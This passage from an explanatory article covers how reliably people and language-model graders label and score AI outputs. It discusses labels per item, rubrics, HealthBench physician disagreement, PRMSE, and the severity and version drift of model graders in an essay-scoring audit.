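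Labelling ordinary work a second time also covers the difficult cases. One disagreement doesn't show which annotator is better, but an annotator who disagrees with many different partners stands out. Examination boards already collect such data. *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory* (Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues, 2020) uses the double and multiple marks from routine monitoring to estimate the reliability of ordinary marking.

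### More items or more labels on each

Money for a second label could instead buy a first label on a new item. Examinations involve the same choice, and Brooks suggests that doubling an examination's length might increase reliability more than marking it twice. Suppose the variance in marks on a one-question examination is 50 from candidates' ability, 20 from their luck with the question and 30 from the examiner's errors. Marking the answer twice gives a reliability of 50/(50 + 20 + 15), or 0.59. Setting two questions and having a different examiner mark each one gives 50/(50 + 10 + 15), or 0.67, because it also halves the variance from luck.

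The same reasoning applies to a language model's average score. Let V be the variance in quality between the model's answers, E the error variance of one label, N the number of items and K the number of labels per item. Then, if the labels' errors are independent:

variance of the average = V/N + E/(N × K)

With a fixed total of labels, N × K doesn't change, so the second term stays the same. Putting more labels on each item leaves fewer items and increases the first term. For 1,000 labels, with V and E both equal to 1:

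| Labels per item | Items | Standard error of the model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.105 |

If new items are free, one label per item gives the most precise average for any positive values of V and E. If each new item costs as much as c labels, the best number of labels per item is the square root of c × E/V. For example, if writing a medical question costs as much as nine labels, and V and E are equal, the best number is three.

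Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google reached a similar conclusion with real ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine-translated segments, with three professional translators judging each document. They repeatedly drew smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a second study confirmed every significant difference found in the first. They recommend rating many documents once each rather than half as many twice.

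The translators often disagreed about single documents, but the disagreements largely averaged out across documents. For translations from English to Chinese, two translators' rankings of the systems on a single document had an average correlation of 0.29. When the rankings used all the documents that both had rated, the correlation was 0.85. Riley and colleagues also advise giving every system's translation of a document to the same translator, so that a harsh translator lowers all the systems' scores.

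Developers also need fewer votes to compare two models when they spread the votes over many prompts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives 2.63/d² as the number of votes needed for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, where d is the distance of the win rate from 0.5. If one model wins 56% of the time, d is 0.06 and the developer needs about 731 votes. This formula assumes that votes are independent. If each prompt gets five votes and votes on the same prompt correlate at 0.3, the developer needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many votes, or about 1,600.

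Other goals, such as deciding which of two particular answers is better, need several labels per item. If 70% of annotators would prefer answer A, a single label favours B 30% of the time, a majority of three favours B 22% of the time, and a majority of five 16%. Measuring disagreement takes even more labels. If people are evenly split over an item, five annotators will vote 5–0 or 4–1 more than a third of the time, which makes it look as if annotators mostly agree on it.

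Adjusting for severity also requires annotators to label some of the same items, but not all of them. A developer who mainly wants an average could collect several labels for a random tenth of the items and one label for each of the rest. The shared tenth would be enough to estimate overall agreement and, if each annotator labels enough of it, severity.

### Why *Forest vs Tree* recommends more labels

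*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the opposite advice. The team, from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, studied how to divide a fixed number of labels so that a test reliably distinguishes a better model from a worse one. They built a simulator and fitted it to human labels, including those from DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety.

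For each simulated item, the program draws a split of opinion, such as 70% "unsafe" and 30% "safe". It then draws K human labels from that split and K outputs from model A, which follows the same split. Model B follows a split with noise added, so it is worse by design. The simulations used totals from 100 to 50,000 labels, and from 1 to 500 labels per item.

Two of the study's metrics show the contrast best. Accuracy compares the most common human label with the model's most common output, while total variation compares the full split of human labels with the full split of model outputs. The table gives the smallest total number of labels that distinguished the models when 30% of model B's split was noise, and the number of labels per item that worked best at that total.

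| Human labels | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, judged in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
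| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

To see why the metric matters, suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic. Model A also says "toxic" 70% of the time, and model B says it 60% of the time. With one label per item, A matches the human label 58% of the time and B 54%, and a test with thousands of similar items can detect this gap. With 100 labels per item, "toxic" is nearly always the most common answer from the people and from both models, so both models get almost perfect accuracy and the gap nearly disappears.

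Total variation, by contrast, calls for more labels per item. A single label makes any split look like 100 to 0, whereas 100 labels can usually show that B's 60% is further from the human 70% than A's split is. So a developer should buy more items if the model is meant to match the majority, and more labels per item if it is meant to reproduce the range of opinion. Korn and Welty (2026) make the same distinction in *Building better AI benchmarks*, although they also say more generally that three to five raters per item are often too few. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting up to 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible for the same total number of responses.

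But the very high numbers in the table are a poor guide to designing a benchmark. At 80 labels per item, 500 labels cover about six conversations, and at 240 per item, 250 labels cover one tweet. That is enough in the simulation because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item. A real model may be good at poetry and bad at medical advice, and six conversations are too few to show that, however many labels each one gets.

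The simulator also treats every label as coming from a new person. In practice each annotator labels many items, so one harsh annotator can shift many labels in the same direction. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when they resampled real labels in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. The total needed for accuracy on the toxicity data rose from 500 to 2,500 labels, and the best number of labels per item for accuracy on DICES rose from one to 40. They also added noise to model B in a different way, so it isn't clear what reversed the advice. Developers therefore can't assume that one label per item is always best for accuracy against a majority vote.

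### Measuring a model in graders

A developer can also express a classifier's performance as a number of graders. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, define a classifier's rater equivalence as the smallest number of people whose combined judgement does as well as the classifier. To calculate it, they set aside one person's label on each item and score the classifier against those labels. They then score panels of one, two, three or more other people against the same labels, and find the smallest panel whose combined labels score as well as the classifier.

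A classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia, with calibrated probabilities, predicted people's judgments about as well as 7.63 people did. A classifier of news credibility did about as well as 0.48 people, so a developer could have matched it by asking one person to judge 48% of the items and using the average rate for the rest. The net votes for images on Reddit predicted which of two images people would prefer about as well as 2.39 people did, although most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

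The unit is easy to understand but can be imprecise. Each extra person improves a panel less than the one before, so for a good classifier a small change in score can change the equivalent panel size by several people. The result also depends on the standard used for scoring. The researchers who built the Wikipedia classifier scored it against the majority of ten people and found that it performed between a panel of three and a panel of five. Resnick and colleagues prefer to score against one person at a time and average the results, because this penalises a classifier more for missing a comment that 90% of people object to than one that 60% object to. Neither method detects a bias that the classifier shares with all the people.

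### How many labels datasets collect

Most comparisons used to train InstructGPT had one label, to save money. Datasets built to study disagreement have many more.

| Data | Labels per item |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons | Usually one |
| LM Arena votes | One for each pair of answers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three after filtering |
| SNLI and MNLI, older tests of language understanding | Five |
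| Wikipedia comments, for personal attacks | 10 to 20 |
| CredBank, for the credibility of news events | 30 |
| DICES, for the safety of conversations | 123 |

Evaluation data usually has three to five labels per item. That is more than a developer needs to estimate a model's average score if new items are cheap, but too few to measure how opinion divides on one item. Pandita and colleagues note that standard evaluations also often lack persistent identifiers for annotators. Without identifiers, outside researchers can't tell whether five harsh labels came from five people or from one person who labelled five items. Recording an anonymous annotator code with each label would solve this without extra annotation.

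## Mark schemes and expert rubrics: what written criteria do and do not fix

A mark scheme or rubric is meant to prevent some disagreements between graders by setting out in advance what every grader should reward, whereas hiring more graders only averages the disagreements out. The teachers in the first American studies had no such guidance. According to ASCD's *Are Grades Reliable?* (2019), a short guide for teachers, Starch and Elliott sent mathematics papers to teachers and asked for grades. Each teacher had to decide alone how much credit to give a correct method with a wrong answer. The guide advises teachers to define the criteria, weight them, and apply the criteria and weights consistently.

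### Agreed points and coarser scales

Ashbaugh came close to testing this advice in 1924. The 55 education students who had been marking the same arithmetic paper saw their results, discussed the pupil's work, and devised a point scheme for each problem. Brookhart and colleagues report that their marks then varied less. The scheme may not explain all of the improvement, because the students already knew the paper and had just heard what their classmates thought of it. In a stricter test, new graders would have used the scheme on a new paper.

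In 1915 Starch tried changing the scale. Twelve teachers marked 24 school compositions, and their marks varied by an average of 4.2 points out of 100. Starch then fitted each teacher's marks to a normal curve with five categories, from Poor to Excellent, and the variation fell to 2.8. Much of that improvement probably came from the curve. Even a harsh teacher has to call some compositions Excellent, so the curve removes differences in severity without changing how anyone ranked the compositions. The curve would also be unfair to a class whose work was mostly good.

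Fewer categories mean fewer borderline cases, because there are fewer boundaries. A pass-or-fail scale has one and an A-to-F scale has four. But each mistake at a boundary has a larger effect on the result. If every grade covers 20 marks, examiners who give 79 and 80 disagree by a whole grade, while examiners who give 61 and 79 appear to agree.

Even with a detailed scheme, examiners' marks can differ widely, as Hartog and Rhodes found in the Special Place examination. Silberstein's 1922 study suggests that a scheme works best when it can state the answer almost completely. When 31 teachers marked the same English paper, their marks for individual questions varied widely, except on a question about syntax, where a scheme can do this.

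### One overall mark or several separate ones

In holistic scoring, a grader gives one mark for the whole work. In analytic scoring, the grader marks each criterion separately and adds up the marks. Analytic scoring has an advantage if the errors on separate criteria are independent, because they partly cancel. Suppose an essay has five criteria worth 20 marks each, and a grader's error on each has a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent, the error in the total has a standard deviation of about 4.5. If a halo effect makes them correlate at 0.5, that rises to 7.7, and a single overall mark could easily have a smaller error.

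The examination evidence doesn't clearly favour either scoring separate criteria or marking by general impression. Hughes, Keeling and Tuck found that scoring separate criteria gave no protection against contrast effects. Britton's team, marking mainly by general impression, got more reliable results than the official examiner, but they used four markers and the board used one.

How separate scores are combined also matters. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compares rankings by people and by model graders using holistic and analytic rubrics. In one of its three comparisons, agreement was clearly lower when people scored holistically and models analytically (a rank correlation of at most 0.40) than the other way round (at least 0.54). In the other two, the difference was negligible. The paper attributes the lower agreement to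 the rule that turned the models' separate scores into a ranking.

Training examiners in the criteria may not be enough either. Brimi's trained teachers still disagreed widely, while the College Board's readers, who had practised together under supervision, agreed closely. Neither study isolated the effect of training, so the comparison only suggests that practice in applying a scheme matters more than knowing its contents.

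### The cost of criteria that are easy to agree on

Graders agree most reliably when they are asked only about things they can check. Suppose the quality of a set of essays has a variance of 100, of which 40 comes from checkable features, such as spelling and the required quotations, and 60 comes from the strength of the argument, which is unrelated to those features. Suppose also that a single grader's errors have a variance of 2 on the checkable features and 60 on the argument.

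| | Rubric with checkable features only | Rubric that also covers argument |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, one grader | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with real quality, one grader | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with real quality, average of four graders | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The narrow rubric is far more reliable than the broad one but measures quality less well. Adding graders greatly improves scores from the broad rubric but hardly improves those from the narrow one, because more graders can't make up for a judgement that the rubric omits.

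In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three undergraduates in Korean language and literature used a 100-point rubric to score six student essays and 24 essays by language models. The models' essays scored higher overall and on organisation and formal features. The students' essays came first or joint first on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, but the readers agreed only weakly on those three criteria. Deleting them to make the rubric more reliable would have widened the models' lead. With only 30 essays and three readers, the result is weak evidence of who writes better, but it shows how the choice of criteria can determine which group scores higher.

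For some tasks, checkable criteria cover most of what matters. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to use software tools safely, using criteria such as whether the agent called a required tool. A program checks every kind of criterion except whether the agent refused a request. For one model, the training cut the average risk score on four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%.

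### How HealthBench uses physicians' criteria

Medical advice is harder to reduce to a checklist. The best-known attempt is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of the test, reports that 262 physicians in 60 countries worked on the original. The test has 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote separate criteria for each one, more than 48,000 in total. Each criterion is worth from −10 to +10 points.

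In the guide's example, a woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors recommend insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The score is the total divided by 22, the maximum number of points. An answer that ignored her fear and invented clinical information, but did everything else right, would score (5 + 7 + 4 − 8) / 22, or 0.36.

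The rubrics emphasize content much more than manner. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, while 8% concern the quality of communication. Physicians who answered without AI scored 0.13, while OpenAI's models of April 2025 scored 0.49 on their own. The scores alone don't show whether the models gave better answers or the physicians wrote short replies that left out points in the rubrics.

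Physicians also validated 34 general criteria, on matters such as recognising an emergency or asking for missing information. These apply to 3,671 of the conversations. Physicians then judged whether particular answers met the criteria, which gave OpenAI a standard for checking model graders.

### When 186 physicians apply the same criteria

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used those judgements to study the physicians themselves. In the data, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged against one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and 77.0% of verdicts were "met".

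Much of the 77.5% agreement could arise by chance, because "met" is so common. Two physicians who each said "met" 77% of the time at random would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or 64.6%, of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or roughly 0.36. This calculation treats the share of unanimous cases as the agreement between two physicians, which is nearly right because 94.1% of cases had exactly two. It also assumes the same pass rate for every physician and criterion. Some criteria are much easier to meet than others, and allowing for that would lower kappa to about 0.25.

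Borgohain and Mariathas used a method based on generalizability theory to divide the variance of the verdicts:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physicians (some are stricter than others) | 2.4% |
| Criteria (some are easier to meet than others) | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

The first figure is encouraging for rubrics. By comparison, severity accounted for 14% of the variance among Starch's ten instructors and 29.1% among the annotators who rated emojis. Asking a yes-or-no question about a stated behaviour seems to reduce the effect of a grader's general harshness, though the tasks differ too much for this comparison to prove it. Removing the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

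Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the disagreement when they interpret the 81.8% as disagreement about particular cases plus momentary inconsistency. Their model has no term for the answer itself, so the 81.8% it leaves unexplained also includes real differences between answers. If two physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and that another does not, the difference between those verdicts counts as unexplained.

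The split rate allows a rough correction. If two physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.1125. The total variance, with a pass rate of 77%, is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 64% of the total variance. Subtracting the 2.4 percentage points due to severity leaves about 61 of the 81.8 points, which come from disagreement about particular answers and momentary error. The other 21 or so come from differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

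Little in the data predicts which cases physicians will disagree on. The choice of criterion explains between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagree. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly. Physicians disagreed more often on criteria with more value-laden wording, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variation. Clearer wording might therefore not help much, although a study of 34 general criteria can't show how much more specific ones would help.

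### Missing facts and medical uncertainty

The most useful clue comes from labels that physicians had given to some of the questions in a separate exercise.

| Physicians' label for the question | Cases | Cases with a split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while uncertainty in the medical evidence made no detectable difference. One likely reason is that the criteria assess how the model responds, and physicians can agree that it should acknowledge unclear evidence. But if someone asks whether to double a dose without naming the drug, each physician has to imagine the missing details. One may assume the drug is harmless and accept a direct answer, while another may assume it is dangerous and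 want the model to ask which drug it is first.

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling such gaps could reduce disagreement. That is plausible, but they compared different questions, and HealthBench applies different criteria to different kinds of question. Criteria about seeking context had the highest split rate, at 30.0%, so the nature of the criteria may explain part of the difference. Researchers could test whether filling the gaps helps by adding the missing facts to the same questions and collecting new answers and verdicts. Even if it does help, most disagreement would probably remain, since these labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits.

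About two physicians per case are also too few to show whether a split reflects a real division of opinion. Two physicians would disagree 23% of the time if, on every case, 87% of physicians would give one verdict and 13% the other. They would also disagree 23% of the time if opinion were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. In the first situation most splits come from an unusual verdict, while in the second they all come from cases that divide the profession. Four physicians per case would help to separate these possibilities, because two-against-two splits would occur on about 8% of cases in the first situation and 17% in the second.

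No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting opinions from momentary error. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline condition, only 53% of the time. From this they suggest that momentary error could make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained variance, but this is a guess based on a different task.

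### Agreement in banking, law and other professions

Other professional evaluations show how much agreement depends on the kind of criterion. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, such as spreadsheets, legal documents and designs. Experts compared unlabelled pieces of work without a rubric, usually for more than an hour per comparison, and could weigh style and layout as well as accuracy. Their agreement score was 70.8%. The measure gives half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so experts who chose at random among win, tie and loss would score about 56%.

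For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 19,356 criteria for 1,100 questions in law and finance. Each criterion had to cover one point, contain everything a grader needs, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer met it. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. But when pairs of experts applied the criteria to answers on 101 tasks, the kappa for their agreement was only 0.589. Experts can agree that an answer should explain the main legal risk but disagree about whether it does.

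Agreement is higher in the newest studies. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two investment bankers independently judged 2,464 criteria on financial models and presentations by AI agents. They agreed on 92.1%, with a kappa of 0.82. Most of these criteria concern something definite, such as whether a figure is correct or a required section is present. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, experts agreed 99.8% of the time, but only after the researchers filtered the criteria to focus on factual, quantitative and structural requirements.

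| Evaluation | What the graders judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKA | Filtered factual, quantitative and structural criteria | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| Investment banking | Mostly checkable criteria | 92.1% | 0.82 |
| PRBench | Criteria on legal and financial reasoning | – | 0.589 |
| HealthBench | General criteria on medical answers | 77.5% | About 0.36 |
| GDPval | Whole pieces of work, without a rubric | 70.8%, with half credit for ties | – |

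The pattern fits the trade-off between agreement and coverage, but the graders and tasks also differ from row to row. Expertise may matter as well, because even a precisely worded criterion can assume knowledge that the grader lacks. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that when non-experts re-marked 367 criteria from ProfBench, another professional benchmark, they matched the experts' verdicts only 64.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.281.

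### Would two experts write the same rubric?

All these figures except GDPval's come from graders who share a rubric, so they don't show whether a different expert would have written the same rubric. PRBench's 93.9% doesn't show this either, because people readily accept a sensible criterion they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) had three trained annotators grade AI answers to ten questions from business-school cases. For each question, the annotators read the same instructor's solution, wrote their own rubrics and used them to grade the same AI answer. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed in length by an average of 3.6. Only 14 of the 30 pairs of scores (46.7%) were within ten percentage points of each other, and on one question the scores ran from 0% to 100%. Yet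 the same annotators judged an automatically written rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable every time.

Each annotator both wrote and applied a rubric, so these differences could have arisen at either stage. A much larger medical study, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), removes most of that ambiguity. Two clinicians independently wrote a rubric for each of 823 consultations, setting out what a good medical note should contain, and a single model grader applied both rubrics to the same ten AI-written notes. The model gave nearly identical scores when it repeated its grading, so most differences between the two rankings must have come from the rubrics.

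Shah and colleagues measured the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two clinicians' rubrics, and the median ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across seven versions of the note-writing software. Without ties, two rankings with a tau of t agree on the better of two notes in (1 + t)/2 of pairs, which here means 69% to 79%. That is close to the 63% to 77% agreement among people who simply chose the better of two chatbot answers or summaries. Writing the criteria down made grading repeatable, but much of the disagreement remained, now over which criteria to use and how to weight them.

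The study's design probably made the rubrics more alike. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on avoiding repetition, and clinicians could start from a ready-made draft. Shah and colleagues also kept only rubrics that reliably scored their author's favourite note above their author's least favourite. On the other hand, agreement was lowest for the last three versions of the software, when most notes scored close to the maximum and their scores differed little.

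Clinicians needed about 18 minutes for each accepted rubric, which costs $29.50 at $100 an hour. They found it hardest to write criteria about treatment plans, who had said what, and patients' emotions. A benchmark's developers could cheaply have a second person write rubrics for a sample of questions, which would show how much the scores depend on who wrote the criteria.

### Rubrics as training rewards

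Developers also use rubrics to train models, in place of a reward model built from preference labels. The model in training writes several answers to a question, a model grader checks each answer against every criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. The training algorithm then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. If the grader judges a criterion little better than chance, some answers get credit by luck.

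Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, tried to remove such criteria. Their method generates 16 answers to each question and has the grader judge each answer five times on every criterion. It then compares two variances:

reliability = B / (B + W/5)

B is the variance between answers in how likely the grader is to say "met". W is the average variance between repeated verdicts on the same answer. Suppose the grader says "met" 90% of the time for half of the answers and 10% for the other half. Then B is 0.16, W is 0.09, and reliability is 0.90. If the rates are 60% and 40%, B is 0.01, W is 0.24, and reliability is 0.17. The method keeps a criterion for that question only if there is at least a 55% chance that its reliability is 0.5 or more. The remaining criteria keep their original weights.

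On HealthBench questions held back from training, a small model scored 49.7% with this filter and 46.2% without it. A larger model scored 74.3% with it and 69.7% without. Removing the same proportion of criteria at random reduced the small model's score to 43.1%, so the choice of criteria mattered. A stricter threshold of 70% removed about a quarter of HealthBench's criteria and lowered the score to 44.6%, which was also below the result with no filter. The same model graded both the training and the test answers, which could have inflated the filter's measured benefit. But in blind comparisons, human experts preferred the filtered model's answer on 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and the unfiltered model's on 9.

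The filter measures how consistent one model grader is with itself, not whether physicians agree about a criterion or whether the criterion is good. Yin and colleagues found that making the grader always choose its most probable output made its verdicts more consistent but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15%. Similarly, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewriting the contested parts of rubrics made model graders agree more with one another but not more with people.

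Yin and colleagues also exempt any criterion worth 8 points or more, positive or negative, so that the filter can't remove a rule against dangerous advice just because the grader applies it inconsistently. A developer who adapted the method to drop criteria on which physicians disagree would need a similar exemption. Without it, the criteria about asking for missing information would be the most likely of HealthBench's general criteria to be dropped.

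## Model graders that apply human standards

Developers increasingly have a language model apply rubrics and rating scales that people designed. They usually accept the model as a grader if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Researchers in educational testing had already applied this standard to essay-scoring software. They took the correlation between two human markers, subtracted the correlation between the software and a human marker, and called the difference "degradation". If it was zero or negative, the software agreed with a human marker at least as well as a second person did.

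The standard is easiest to meet where human marks are least reliable. Suppose each mark is the script's true mark, which Edgeworth defined as the average of the marks all competent examiners would give, plus a random error. If two people's marks correlate at r, each person's marks correlate with the true marks at √r. A model whose scores correlate with the true marks at m will correlate with one person's marks at m√r, provided its errors are independent of that person's. The model therefore matches human agreement whenever m is at least √r. The table shows this for a model with m = 0.80.

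| Correlation between two people | Lowest m that passes | This model's correlation with one person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.51 | Passes |
| 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.59 | Passes |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 | Fails |

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, demonstrated the problem with simulated marks, because nobody knows the true mark of a real essay. One simulated scoring system correlated with the true marks at 0.91. Its correlation with the average of two people's marks was 0.86 when those people agreed well and 0.69 when they agreed poorly. The worst systems correlated with the true marks at 0.71, even though their errors were so large that giving every answer the average mark would have been about as accurate. By the formula above, these systems would correlate at about 0.45 with a marker from the least reliable group.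 Markers in that group correlated with each other at only 0.40, so even these systems would have passed.

### Removing human error from the comparison

Loukina and colleagues recommend a measure called proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, which Shelby Haberman proposed in 2008. It estimates how well a model predicts the true marks, although nobody can observe them. The calculation has four steps:

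1. Have two people independently mark a random sample of the answers. Half the average squared difference between their marks is E, the variance of one person's errors.
2. Subtract E from the variance of the human marks. The result is T, the variance of the true marks.
3. Subtract E from the average squared difference between the model's scores and the human marks. The result is D, the model's average squared distance from the true marks.
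4. PRMSE = 1 − D/T.

Suppose the human marks have a variance of 100 and the average squared difference between two people's marks is 80. Then E is 40 and T is 60. If the model's average squared difference from one person's marks is 55, D is 15 and PRMSE is 0.75. Without the correction, the result would be 1 − 55/100, or 0.45, because the marker's errors would be counted as the model's. In the simulations, the uncorrected figure for one system ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on who had marked the answers, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. The true value was 0.80.

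PRMSE also accounts for severity, which correlation ignores. In the example above, a model that gave every answer five marks too few would have a D of 25 and a PRMSE of 0.58.

The method needs a lot of double marking. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 answers with two marks each, or about 500 if the two sets of marks correlate above 0.65. With 100 answers and unreliable markers, some estimates of PRMSE came out at about 1.6, although the maximum is 1. A developer with one label per item can't calculate PRMSE. The correction also assumes that people's errors are random, so a model grader that favours confident prose, as most annotators do, will get credit for it.

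### Twelve models and the same essays

The best evidence on severity in model graders comes from an audit by Sunkavalli, who fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. The audit used 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, which has a scale from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 came from ASAP, a public collection of English essays, each marked by two trained people. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored each ENEM essay three times, and eleven of them did the same for the ASAP essays.

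On the ENEM essays, the models' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Their average scores were much further apart, as these five show:

| Model | Correlation with human scores | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 |
| Nova Lite | 0.47 | −148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 |

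A school that chose its grader by correlation would slightly prefer Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Llama 3.3, but its pupils would score 219 points lower on average on the same essays. The difference matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's.

Trained human markers differ far less in severity than the models do. On the ASAP essays, the two human markers' averages differed by no more than 1% of the score range, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven graders will cover a wider range than two, but the standard deviation of the models' averages was still 8 to 15 times the estimate from the two humans. The models look more like teachers who have never marked together. Severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the models' ENEM scores, close to the 14% among Starch's ten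 instructors.

Errors in the human marks partly explain the low correlations. On one ASAP set, the two people's marks correlated at 0.62, and the best model's scores correlated with one person's marks at 0.69. If their errors were independent, the model's scores correlated with the true marks at about 0.88, compared with 0.79 for one trained person's marks. So a model grader can rank essays well and still give them marks far from what they deserve.

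A model's severity also depends on its instructions. Sunkavalli found that paraphrasing the English rubric considerably changed the models' order from harsh to lenient, while paraphrasing the Portuguese one hardly changed it. Asking for one overall ENEM score instead of five separate ones shifted some models by as much as 0.79 standard deviations.

Each model was also harsher on some essays than on others. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Part of this difference is a statistical effect: essays with very low human scores include some that a person marked too low by mistake, so any second grader will tend to score them higher. Sunkavalli checked for this on ASAP by sorting essays by one person's marks and comparing the models' marks with the other person's. The models still avoided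 the ends of the scale on two of the four essay sets, but the third set showed no such effect and the fourth showed the opposite.

### New versions and repeated calls

An examiner's severity may drift over a week of marking, but a model grader's can change overnight when its provider replaces it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same ENEM essays:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
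|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They followed no pattern, even within one family of models, so a developer can't predict the next one. A developer can't always keep using the old version either. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study, so it has no ASAP scores.

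Agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, also changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that only severity would shift. A developer who tracks agreement may therefore notice a change, but scoring a fixed set of essays with both versions works better because it also shows the size and direction of the shift. With 20 essays, this check would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays.

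Developers sometimes ask a model grader for several scores and average them, because the same model can give different scores to the same essay. Averaging made the scores more stable but not more accurate. Nine of the 12 models reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single call and the other three needed two, but this measures only how consistent a model's scores are across calls. Differences between repeated calls made up 7.8% of the variance in ENEM scores, which is the most that additional calls to each model could remove. Lasting differences between the models made up 32%.

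After three calls, the best model was still less accurate than a second trained person on three of the four ASAP sets. On one of those three, its typical error was 3.54 points, compared with 1.88 between the two people. Averaging different models would reduce the errors particular to each one, but 11 of the 12 graded more harshly than humans on ENEM, so the average of all 12 would still be about 88 points too low.

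### Two predictions that failed

Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity changed which model agreed most with people. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of models, but the largest reversal was 0.029 in weighted kappa, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107. This is weak evidence that severity makes no difference to such rankings, because the models' kappas ranged only from 0.18 to 0.38, so the test could have detected only a very large reversal.

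The other prediction was that models would show more halo than trained people. When Sunkavalli had the models score the same ASAP essays on the same criteria as the people, the median model showed less. On one set of essays its halo correlation was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On the other it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. The first comparison had found more halo in the models, with an average correlation of 0.26 against 0.15 for people, but the models had scored Brazilian essays and the people had scored ASAP ones, with different criteria.

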